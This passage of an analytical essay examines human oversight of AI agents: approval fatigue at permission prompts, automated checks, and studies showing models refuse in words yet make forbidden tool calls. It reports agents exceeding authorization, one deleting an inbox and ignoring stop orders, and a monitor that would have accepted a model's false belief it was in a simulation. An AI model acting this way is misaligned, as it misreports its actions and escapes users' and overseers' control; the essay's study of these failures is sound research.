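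Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this criticism to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills an overseer needs. Their position paper draws on earlier studies, mostly of other kinds of automation. Green's demand for evidence is fair to apply to permission prompts, and researchers have now run a few experiments to try to meet it.

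### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. When it blocks one, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

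The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed level throughout.

In Anthropic's case-by-case comparison, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode let through. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that the testers were especially good at catching the commands auto mode missed,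 as a second safeguard should be.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code, chose the test, and published the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The change also has commercial appeal, since the company reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but everyone who decided what counted as a dangerous command, and when to show it, had a stake in the result.

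The testers had little to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own unpublished work has a reason to stop that the testers lacked, and also knows the folder names. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, so a developer working alone at 11 p.m. might do worse than the testers did.

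One staged command per person is also a small sample of what agents do. Real dangerous commands often arise from the task and look like a reasonable next step, which may make them harder for people and software to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized. Anthropic called auto mode a great improvement for people who had switched off all safeguards, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

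The August announcement leaves out two details that would help interpret the result. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the check would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. Those rates matter because a check that blocks everything catches 100% of the dangerous commands. In the March tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. Anthropic also did not explain how the research firm chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect which testers were still there to see a late one, since a tester who clicks "yes" without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner than a careful one.

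Willison wrote about the study the next day and pointed out the gap between 13.6% and 89%. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Anthropic also reports that serious unintended harm was more common in manually approved sessions than in auto mode, but that comparison comes from the same company and has other problems.

### Experiments by outside researchers

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran the closest independent comparison. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. They refused the overreaching actions 59.6% of the time, a far better result than Anthropic's testers achieved.

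*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what the approval prompt shows. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. One group saw an ordinary short prompt, and another saw the original instruction, the history of the file, and a sentence stating what sending it would do.

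| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands in a coding session | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, plain descriptions of everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

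The rows differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Declining travel insurance is a matter of taste, for example, while Anthropic called its commands clearly dangerous. But much of the difference in catch rates probably comes from how often bad requests appeared. They were common in the two independent studies and rare in Anthropic's, as they are in ordinary work. People are worse at spotting things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in 100 did. The higher catch rates in the independent studies are therefore likely to fall in daily use.

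Yan also tested a model that let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. An automated check that refers actions to a person stops only the ones that person rejects, unlike a check that blocks actions outright.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The March figure was 93%. Such high rates don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though critics often cite them as proof. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A test like the planted command is needed to distinguish a careful user with a well-behaved agent from a user who isn't looking.

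People's reports about themselves are more telling, if only because they are unflattering. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

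Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that is not statistically reliable. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Telling developers about the danger would therefore not obviously solve the problem.

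### Plans and single commands

Users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work, when the user is still thinking about what they want. The user is also the authority on whether the plan matches what they want. Anyone can tell that they wanted the old checkout page repaired rather than replaced, whereas judging whether a command is safe may require knowledge of the shell, the folders and what the last script did.

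However, many of the rejections in the 39% must be ordinary corrections rather than responses to a danger, like the ones chatbot users make when they ask for three sentences instead of a page. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to check it. The figure shows that users read plans and respond to them, but it doesn't measure how many would notice a harmful step.

Plans can also leave out the step that does the damage. Sebastien Guillemot rejected his agent's first design for a cleanup script, and a later test deleted his home directory anyway. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan therefore helps users settle what they want, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

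### Fewer prompts, or better ones

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a budget, so that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful. As a rough calculation from the figures in Anthropic's experiment, suppose that users catch 5% of the dangerous commands they are asked about when an agent asks about everything (the late-session rate), and 17% when it asks rarely (the early rate). Users of the second agent then catch more overall if it asks about at least 30% of the dangerous commands, because 0.3 × 17% is just over 5%. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in the catch rate. Even if the second agent asked about every dangerous command, its users would still miss about five out of six.

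Yan's results don't support the simple version of this idea, either. Participants who set rules in advance saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. A session of 18 actions may be too short for anyone to tire. The participants with rules may also have felt that they had already taken care of safety, although 81% of their rules were "ask me".

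Better prompts look more promising, but they take longer to answer. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 55% of bad requests with the short prompt and 24% with the one that stated the consequence. Most of that improvement came from the added information, since a plain log with the same facts brought the share down to 32.5%. The further gain from organizing those facts was not statistically reliable. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At that rate, fifty decisions would take nearly half an hour, and few people who bought an agent to save time will spend that long on approvals. A clearer display can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

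A company can test whether its approvers catch mistakes, however its approval process is designed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes sending approvers requests that contain a serious mistake, and using software to block the action if they approve it. If approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its owner claims. Airports test screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Such tests also make bad requests more common, which may keep approvers more alert.

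### Supervising by interruption

A user can let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users, with around ten sessions of experience, interrupted it in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, although they also let it run without approval more often.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they have given up another way to stop the agent. Someone who approves every action can refuse the next prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run freely, they can stop it only by interrupting. The figures also fit the idea that experience makes people better supervisors, who ignore routine actions and step in when it matters. But interrupting 9% of turns isn't obviously more supervision than refusing 3% of prompts, because one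 turn can contain many prompts. If a turn contained ten prompts and the user had a 3% chance of refusing each, about a quarter of turns would include a refusal. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise from 5% to 9%, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Interruption suits human attention better in one respect, because the user decides when to look and can judge the direction of the work as a whole. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents watched their agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or was changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

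Those first three problems unfold over minutes, so a person who glances at the screen now and then has a fair chance of noticing them, but a destructive command can finish in a second. Attention also seems to depend on something visibly going wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that triggered no warning, while feeling confident that they had looked properly.

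Interrupting also works only if the agent stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

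## Do models that refuse in chat also refuse when they can act?

People approve many of the dangerous commands that agents show them, so safety depends heavily on whether the model proposes such commands at all. In chat, models refuse many harmful requests before a reader has anything to judge. The argument about readers usually includes the assumption that a model keeps refusing when it becomes an agent. If so, moving from chat to action changes the catch rate *c* and the share *a* of uncaught outputs that take effect, but not *p*, the share of outputs that would do harm. Researchers have tested this assumption in several experiments by asking models for something harmful and recording whether they make the tool call.

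### How models learn to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with fraud. Developers then train it on comparisons of answers, made by people or another AI model, until it tends to write the preferred kind of answer. For a harmful request, that is a refusal, and this part of the process is called refusal training.

In chat, a model that answers only "I can't help with that" has withheld its help. An agent can write the same words and still make a tool call that carries out the request. Suppose a user asks a hospital's agent for patient records they have no right to see. The agent could query the database and then reply that it can't share patient data. Anyone who read only the reply would count it as a refusal.

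If training rewarded only written answers, it did not directly teach the model what to do about the call. The model may have learned a general rule against helping with fraud, which would cover both words and actions, or it may have learned only what to write after a request that looks like fraud.

### Browser agents, AgentHarm and SafeArena

Early evidence suggested that refusals in chat often did not carry over to agents. For *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for an agent with a web browser. When asked plainly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent.

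*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents simulated tools and 110 openly malicious tasks, each in four versions. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the direct requests, GPT-4o 48.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% and Llama 3.1 405B 88.3%. Adding a basic instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6%. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 250 harmful tasks on copies of four kinds of website. GPT-4o attempted 68.7% of them and completed 34.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 36.0%.

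These last two sets of figures cover only agents. They show that many agents complied, but not how much less often each model refused as an agent than in chat. They also show that models from the same period differed greatly, so results for GPT-4o can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, published in February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira compared what six leading models wrote with what they did. The models played assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT operations, with four or five simulated tools in each field. In seven scenarios per field, a user asked for something forbidden. The user asked plainly in two of these and used known techniques for getting round a model's safeguards in the other five. In two more scenarios, the user asked for permitted data. Variations and repetitions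 of these scenarios produced 17,420 results.

Software compared each tool call with fixed rules and searched the model's final message for a refusal. The researchers also varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorized, and one encouraged it to use its tools. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call when the user asked for something forbidden.

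| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the result by 21 percentage points for Claude and by 57 for GPT-5.2. A company that tested GPT-5.2 with one prompt and released it with another could therefore be badly wrong about how it would behave. DeepSeek did better when encouraged to use tools, apparently because it then made fewer calls of every kind, though why it made fewer calls is unknown.

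Even with the safety prompt, models made a forbidden call but refused in their final text in 219 of about 4,500 runs, or roughly 5%. All six models did this at least once. Models made forbidden calls in about 36% of the same runs, so only around one in seven runs with a forbidden call also included a refusal, and in the rest the model simply complied.

How often a written refusal can be trusted matters more to someone who monitors an agent by reading its replies. With the safety prompt, 1.0% of Claude's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 31.3% of DeepSeek's. With the tool-encouraging prompt, the figures were 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

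Some of these mismatches are less blatant than they sound. The calls came before the final message, so a model may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made only one forbidden call. Looking up a patient's records without permission still violates the patient's privacy, though less seriously than sending them to a stranger.

Claude's lead can also be interpreted in two ways. With the neutral prompt, it used no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules just 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoided tools and was not much better at judging which calls were allowed. But a successful refusal also involves no calls, so leaving out those runs excludes the successful refusals. Deciding between the two interpretations would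 require knowing how readily Claude used tools when the request was legitimate.

When Claude did make a forbidden call, it had usually mentioned the risk in its written reasoning. In one run, it identified the request as manipulation but still tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. They did in that run, and the software blocked the calls. Claude was relying on a later safeguard, much as a chatbot's developer may rely on the reader.

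### The same request with and without tools

Tools were available throughout that experiment, so it can't show whether the models would have refused the same requests in an ordinary chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a chat version of a request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and a more insistent user. Half the sets were harmful, which gave 384 harmful requests for each of five open models. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe.

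The main measure is what the researchers call conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, a model refuses 75 in chat and answers the other 25. When it is given tools and the same 100 requests, it makes unsafe calls on 54, of which it had refused 39 in chat and answered 15. The conditioned divergence is 39 ÷ 75, or 52%. The 15 don't count because the model hadn't refused them in chat. A model that refused only 10 requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 5 of those would score about the same, 50%, although it is much less safe in chat.

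The imaginary model closely resembles Qwen3-14B, which had the highest divergence of the five. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call where the model had not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
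| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on those it had not. Llama's rate was less than half as high on the refused requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower. Chat refusals were a worse guide to which model was safer, since Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat but had unsafe call rates of 52% and 23%.

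A more insistent user raised the divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but made little or no difference for the other models. Replacing a neutral prompt with a safety prompt lowered the divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Interpreting a low score requires knowing how often the model uses tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it would be a less useful agent.

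A model can write a harmful response without calling a tool, and conditioned divergence doesn't count such responses. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. One of the models, Mistral-7B, fetched the page for 7.8% of requests, but 67.2% of its responses were harmful, and it wrote nearly all of those without using the tool.

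### What changes inside the model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Gupta and colleagues averaged these numbers separately for harmful and harmless chat requests, then took the difference between the two averages. Earlier research had called such a difference the "refusal direction" because strengthening or weakening it could make chat models refuse more or less. How far a new request lies along this direction gives a rough internal refusal signal.

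With tools present, the signal was weaker in every model except Llama. In all five models, the signal tended to be weaker when the model made an unsafe call. When an unsafe case and a safe case were picked at random, the unsafe one had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then restored the signal to its level in chat to see whether the refusals would return. This removed 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. Where an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. Raising the signal much higher removed nearly all unsafe calls, but it also eliminated most harmless tool use or made the output incoherent. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, and it explains only part of the gap.

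In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which refusals start to fail. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm in different setups. An agent-style system prompt with no tools made little difference. When the models could see the relevant tools but were told to answer in prose, refusal rates fell by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the models were told to use the tools, the total fall ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

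With tools, the models generally began refusing only at a higher level of apparent harm than in chat, although the researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal numbers. Giving these models tools changed both what they could do (their affordances) and how readily they refused (their disposition).

### Simulated tools and reworded requests

None of these tests took place in a real hospital or bank. Cartagena and Teixeira gave models tools that returned whatever they asked for, without passwords or limits, and treat the results from runs without blocking as an upper bound on what models would attempt. Gupta and colleagues never ran the tool calls, so a model could not see a result and stop.

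A forbidden call may also cause no harm. For example, one of Gupta and colleagues' rules counts a call as unsafe if the model leaves a required authorization field empty, but a real system might reject that call. Their rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests. In *Mind the GAP*, the share was 3.8% overall but 14.2% for DeepSeek.

The differences in wording are a more serious problem. Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in the prompts for their tool versions but mentioned none in the chat version. Kumar and colleagues likewise added details such as the recipient of an email. Part of each gap may therefore come from the change in wording. Wording probably doesn't explain all of it, because Rodríguez and colleagues kept their requests the same and still found a drop in refusals. However, they had to measure refusal differently, using an AI judge in chat and the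 absence of the relevant call with tools. A model that was willing but unable to make the call would count as refusing, so their method may understate the drop.

Models can refuse in writing while making a harmful call even without the adversarial prompts used in *Mind the GAP*. Nawal and colleagues used plain requests and found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful calls.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violations rose from 0% in a chatbot condition to as much as 85% with tools. This is one of the most striking comparisons but also one of the least informative, because the violations were operational and a model without tools cannot commit them.

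Nearly all of the experiments use requests that a model should recognize as harmful, and the reader was not a safeguard in those cases. They don't test whether a model that refuses to help with fraud will also avoid deleting the wrong folder, or what unrequested actions agents take in ordinary use.

### Newer models

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to judge refusals, but they tested models that were small or old by late 2026. Newer models have not consistently done better. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 12B still refused 78% of requests when told to use its tools, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused 79%. But Qwen3-32B's refusal rate fell by 67 percentage points, compared with 28 for the older Llama 3.1 70B.

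*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. In its main experiments, every model refused less often with tools than without, on every set of tests. But the average rate of failure to refuse rose only from 22.1% to 26.3% for the proprietary models, and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's rise of 4.5 points is much smaller than GPT-4o's 62 points as a browser agent, although the tests are too different to show a trend. Opus 4.6 was no longer current by December 2026.

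Results are similarly mixed for a different threat, instructions planted by outsiders. In *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, but 40% to 49% of all attacks on it succeeded, depending on the agent software used.

### Can training make actions safe?

Training on written refusals may not fully carry over to actions. Li and Zhao argue that training models on their actions as well can't fix this, because the text doesn't show what the user authorized or whose instruction the agent is following. Training can then teach only the surface signs of danger, in their view. They also claim that safety training can leave a model less safe than before.

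Their evidence comes from three earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist planted instructions deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks of a certain kind, while the original model refused. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. In another study, leading models without this training kept to the authority a task required in fewer than 15% of requests, partly because broad tools are easier to call. A tool that works on a whole account often needs fewer details than one that works on a single folder.

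Li and Zhao would instead enforce least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Software outside the model would compare each action with what the user had granted, then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person. Restricting Replit's agent to a practice database would have been a simple example. *Mind the GAP* offers some support. When software blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but under the neutral prompt all six models leaked less personal data in their replies.

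Training on actions can also make a model worse at using tools. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a small model after safety training designed for agents, and its score for using tools over several steps fell from 64% to 17%. The method's inventors had reported little loss, but they used easier tasks.

Still, the evidence doesn't establish that training on written refusals can't reduce harmful actions. One model that became less safe after training shows only that training can backfire. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on just 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in any example. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three of the models, which continued to use the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use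 to some degree. They trained each model only once and call the work a pilot, but the three successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals in words have no bearing on actions.

Some failures to refuse may also occur because the surrounding software gives the model no clear way to decline. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added a step for reasoning about safety and made refusal one of the actions an agent could choose. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks without these additions and over 90% with them, while still completing at least 93% of the harmless tasks. GPT-4o refused nearly half of the direct requests in AgentHarm, so its refusal rate of zero without the additions probably reflects the setup as much as the model.

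The argument about missing information also has a gap, because a model that hasn't been told what the user authorized can ask. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a training method that rewards agents for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones, and seeking the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. This brings back the approval prompt and its weaknesses, but an agent trained this way only has to recognize that an action is sensitive and can leave the question of permission to the user.

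Least privilege does not stop a user who intends harm. A fraudster who connects an agent to their own email account has given it all the permissions it needs to send fraudulent messages, so a permissions check would not block them. Li and Zhao count obeying a malicious request as unsafe, but they leave open which kinds of harm the model itself should still be trained to refuse.

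## Was the low harm of chat due to the models or to their readers?

A chatbot's refusals are an uncertain guide to what the same model will do with tools, and the accident record of chat is a worse one. The record shows how much harm reached the world, and that depended on the readers as well as the models. In the letters used so far, with *H* for the share of outputs that end in harm,

*H* = *p* × *a* × (1 − *c*)

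where *p* is the share of outputs that are dangerous to carry out, *c* the share of those that readers catch, and *a* the share of the rest that people act on. Outsiders can observe *H*, at best. They can't see the other three.

Suppose one chat output in 100,000 ends in harm. Very different models fit that figure, like the careful and the careless one in the first section. (The numbers are invented.)

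| Dangerous outputs (*p*) | Share that gets past readers, *a*(1 − *c*) | Harm if software ran every output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |

A longer record doesn't help to choose between the rows. If a million independent outputs did no harm, we could be 95% confident that *H* is below about 3 in a million. But if only 1% of dangerous outputs got past the readers, we could say only that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000. A billion outputs without harm would lower both limits a thousandfold, but the limit on *p* would still be 100 times the limit on *H*.

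Dividing the credit for safety between models and readers by percentage also makes little sense, because *H* is a product. In the same way, no particular share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. It is more useful to ask how much *H* would change without the reader.

### What removing the reader costs

If software runs every output of the same model on the same tasks, *a* becomes 1, *c* becomes 0, and *H* rises to *p*. Removing the reader therefore multiplies harm by 1/(*a*(1 − *c*)), where *a* and *c* are the values with a reader.

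Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands at permission prompts. If a reader catches that share and acts on everything else, the multiplier is 1/0.864, or about 1.16. If an imaginary chat user catches 20% of dangerous outputs and acts on only a tenth of the rest, the multiplier is 1/(0.1 × 0.8), or 12.5. In the puzzle experiments, people consulted the assistant and accepted its wrong answer in about 42% of the trials where it had one ready, which gives a multiplier of about 2.4. These multipliers are illustrations, since none of the figures comes from a count of harm in ordinary chat.

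Much of the case against relying on human oversight is that people are bad at catching errors. But the worse readers are at catching errors, the less protection is lost by removing them. If they caught nothing and acted on everything, removing them would change nothing, and the low harm of chat would need some other explanation. Someone who believes both that readers are very bad at spotting errors and that readers kept chat safe has to believe they did so mostly by not acting on the advice.

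That view is coherent, and it is probably right for idle questions and unread drafts. But it changes what the loss consists of, because advice left unused does no good either. In the second example, the harm per action carried out, rather than per output, is *p*(1 − *c*), and removing the reader raises it by a factor of only 1.25. The other factor of ten comes from carrying out ten times as many actions. A company could truthfully report that its agent was only 25% more dangerous per finished job than its chatbot, while its customers had more than twelve times as many accidents.

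All of this assumes that *p* stays fixed. The refusal experiments give reason to doubt that, since several models refused harmful requests less often once they had tools.

### Severity and shared mistakes

The formula counts a misspelled name and a wiped database as one harm each. Suppose that 1 output in 100 contains an error that costs $10, and 1 in 100,000 contains one that costs $100,000. If software acted on every output, the small errors would cost an average of 10 cents per output and the severe ones $1. The table shows two imaginary groups of readers, who act on any errors they don't catch.

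| What readers catch | Overall catch rate | Cost per output with readers | Increase without readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of small errors, 95% of severe ones | 20% | $0.13 | 8.5 times |
| 80% of small errors, no severe ones | 80% | $1.02 | 1.08 times |

The overall catch rates alone would suggest increases of 1.25 times and 5 times. A catch rate averaged over all errors can therefore badly understate or overstate the reader's value. It is hard to say which group real readers resemble. In one survey, most agent users reported taking more care over deletions and other sensitive requests, which suggests they are closer to the group in the first row. But the most damaging commands often look routine, and in those cases the second row is the better match.

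The formula also treats *p* and *c* as separate, but both depend on which errors the model makes. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 90 obvious and 10 subtle. Readers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so 13.5 get through on average. If a better model makes only the 10 subtle errors, *p* falls by 90%, but harm falls only by a third, from 13.5 to 9, because readers were already catching nearly all the obvious errors. The catch rate drops from 86.5% to 10%, though readers are as attentive as before. Removing them would have multiplied harm by 7.4 with the old model, but would multiply it by only 1.1 with the new one. If real models improved in this way, readers may account for much of the low harm in 2023 but little of it by 2026.

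Correlated mistakes also weaken the safeguards that companies layer together. In Anthropic's planted-command test, 110 commands got past both the tester and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The difference is modest, partly because the testers caught so few commands that correlation could add only a few to the number both missed.

A more troubling example comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning, and it would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. An automated reader that relies on the model's account of a situation can repeat the model's mistake, as the lawyers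 in *Mata* did.

### Other explanations for a clean record

Readers are one candidate among several. Each of the others leads to a different expectation about agents.

| Explanation | Why chat looks safe | What to expect when software runs the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Good dispositions | Models tended to behave well | Harm stays low, if the disposition carries over |
| Weak capabilities | Models couldn't produce anything very dangerous that worked | Severe harm becomes more likely as models improve, with or without readers |
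| Low stakes | Most requests could hardly hurt anyone | Harm depends on which jobs people hand over |
| Provider filters | Companies' software blocked dangerous requests and replies | Harm stays low where filters also cover actions |
| Under-reporting | Much of the harm never became known | Reports may rise faster than harm does |

The first three explanations all affect harm through *p*, so we could not tell from even an exact value of *p* whether the models were well behaved, too weak to do damage, or used for harmless tasks.

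Under-reporting adds another unknown, the share *r* of harms that people learn of. The public record shows only *r* × *H*. If *r* is one in 100, a recorded rate of 1 in 100,000 means a true rate of 1 in 1,000. And *r* probably changes when no person reads the output before it takes effect. Someone whose drive was wiped by an agent knows at once that something happened, and the agent's log shows what. Someone who took bad tax advice from a chatbot may get a penalty two years later and never connect the two. So if reported accidents jumped after agents became common, that would be weak evidence that harm had risen by as much.

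Outsiders can't easily tell how much harm filters prevent, because they don't know when the filters are running. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. This was an accidental test of removing the filters, but a poor one, because people paid to judge a model's answers are unlikely to want a weapon. An absence of harm among them would be little evidence of what the filters do among the public.

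### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to how this question is framed. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without first specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Nothing in the text is malicious, so a model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails.

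On this view, a model has no single *p*, because the same output has a different chance of doing harm in a marketing department than in a fraud ring.

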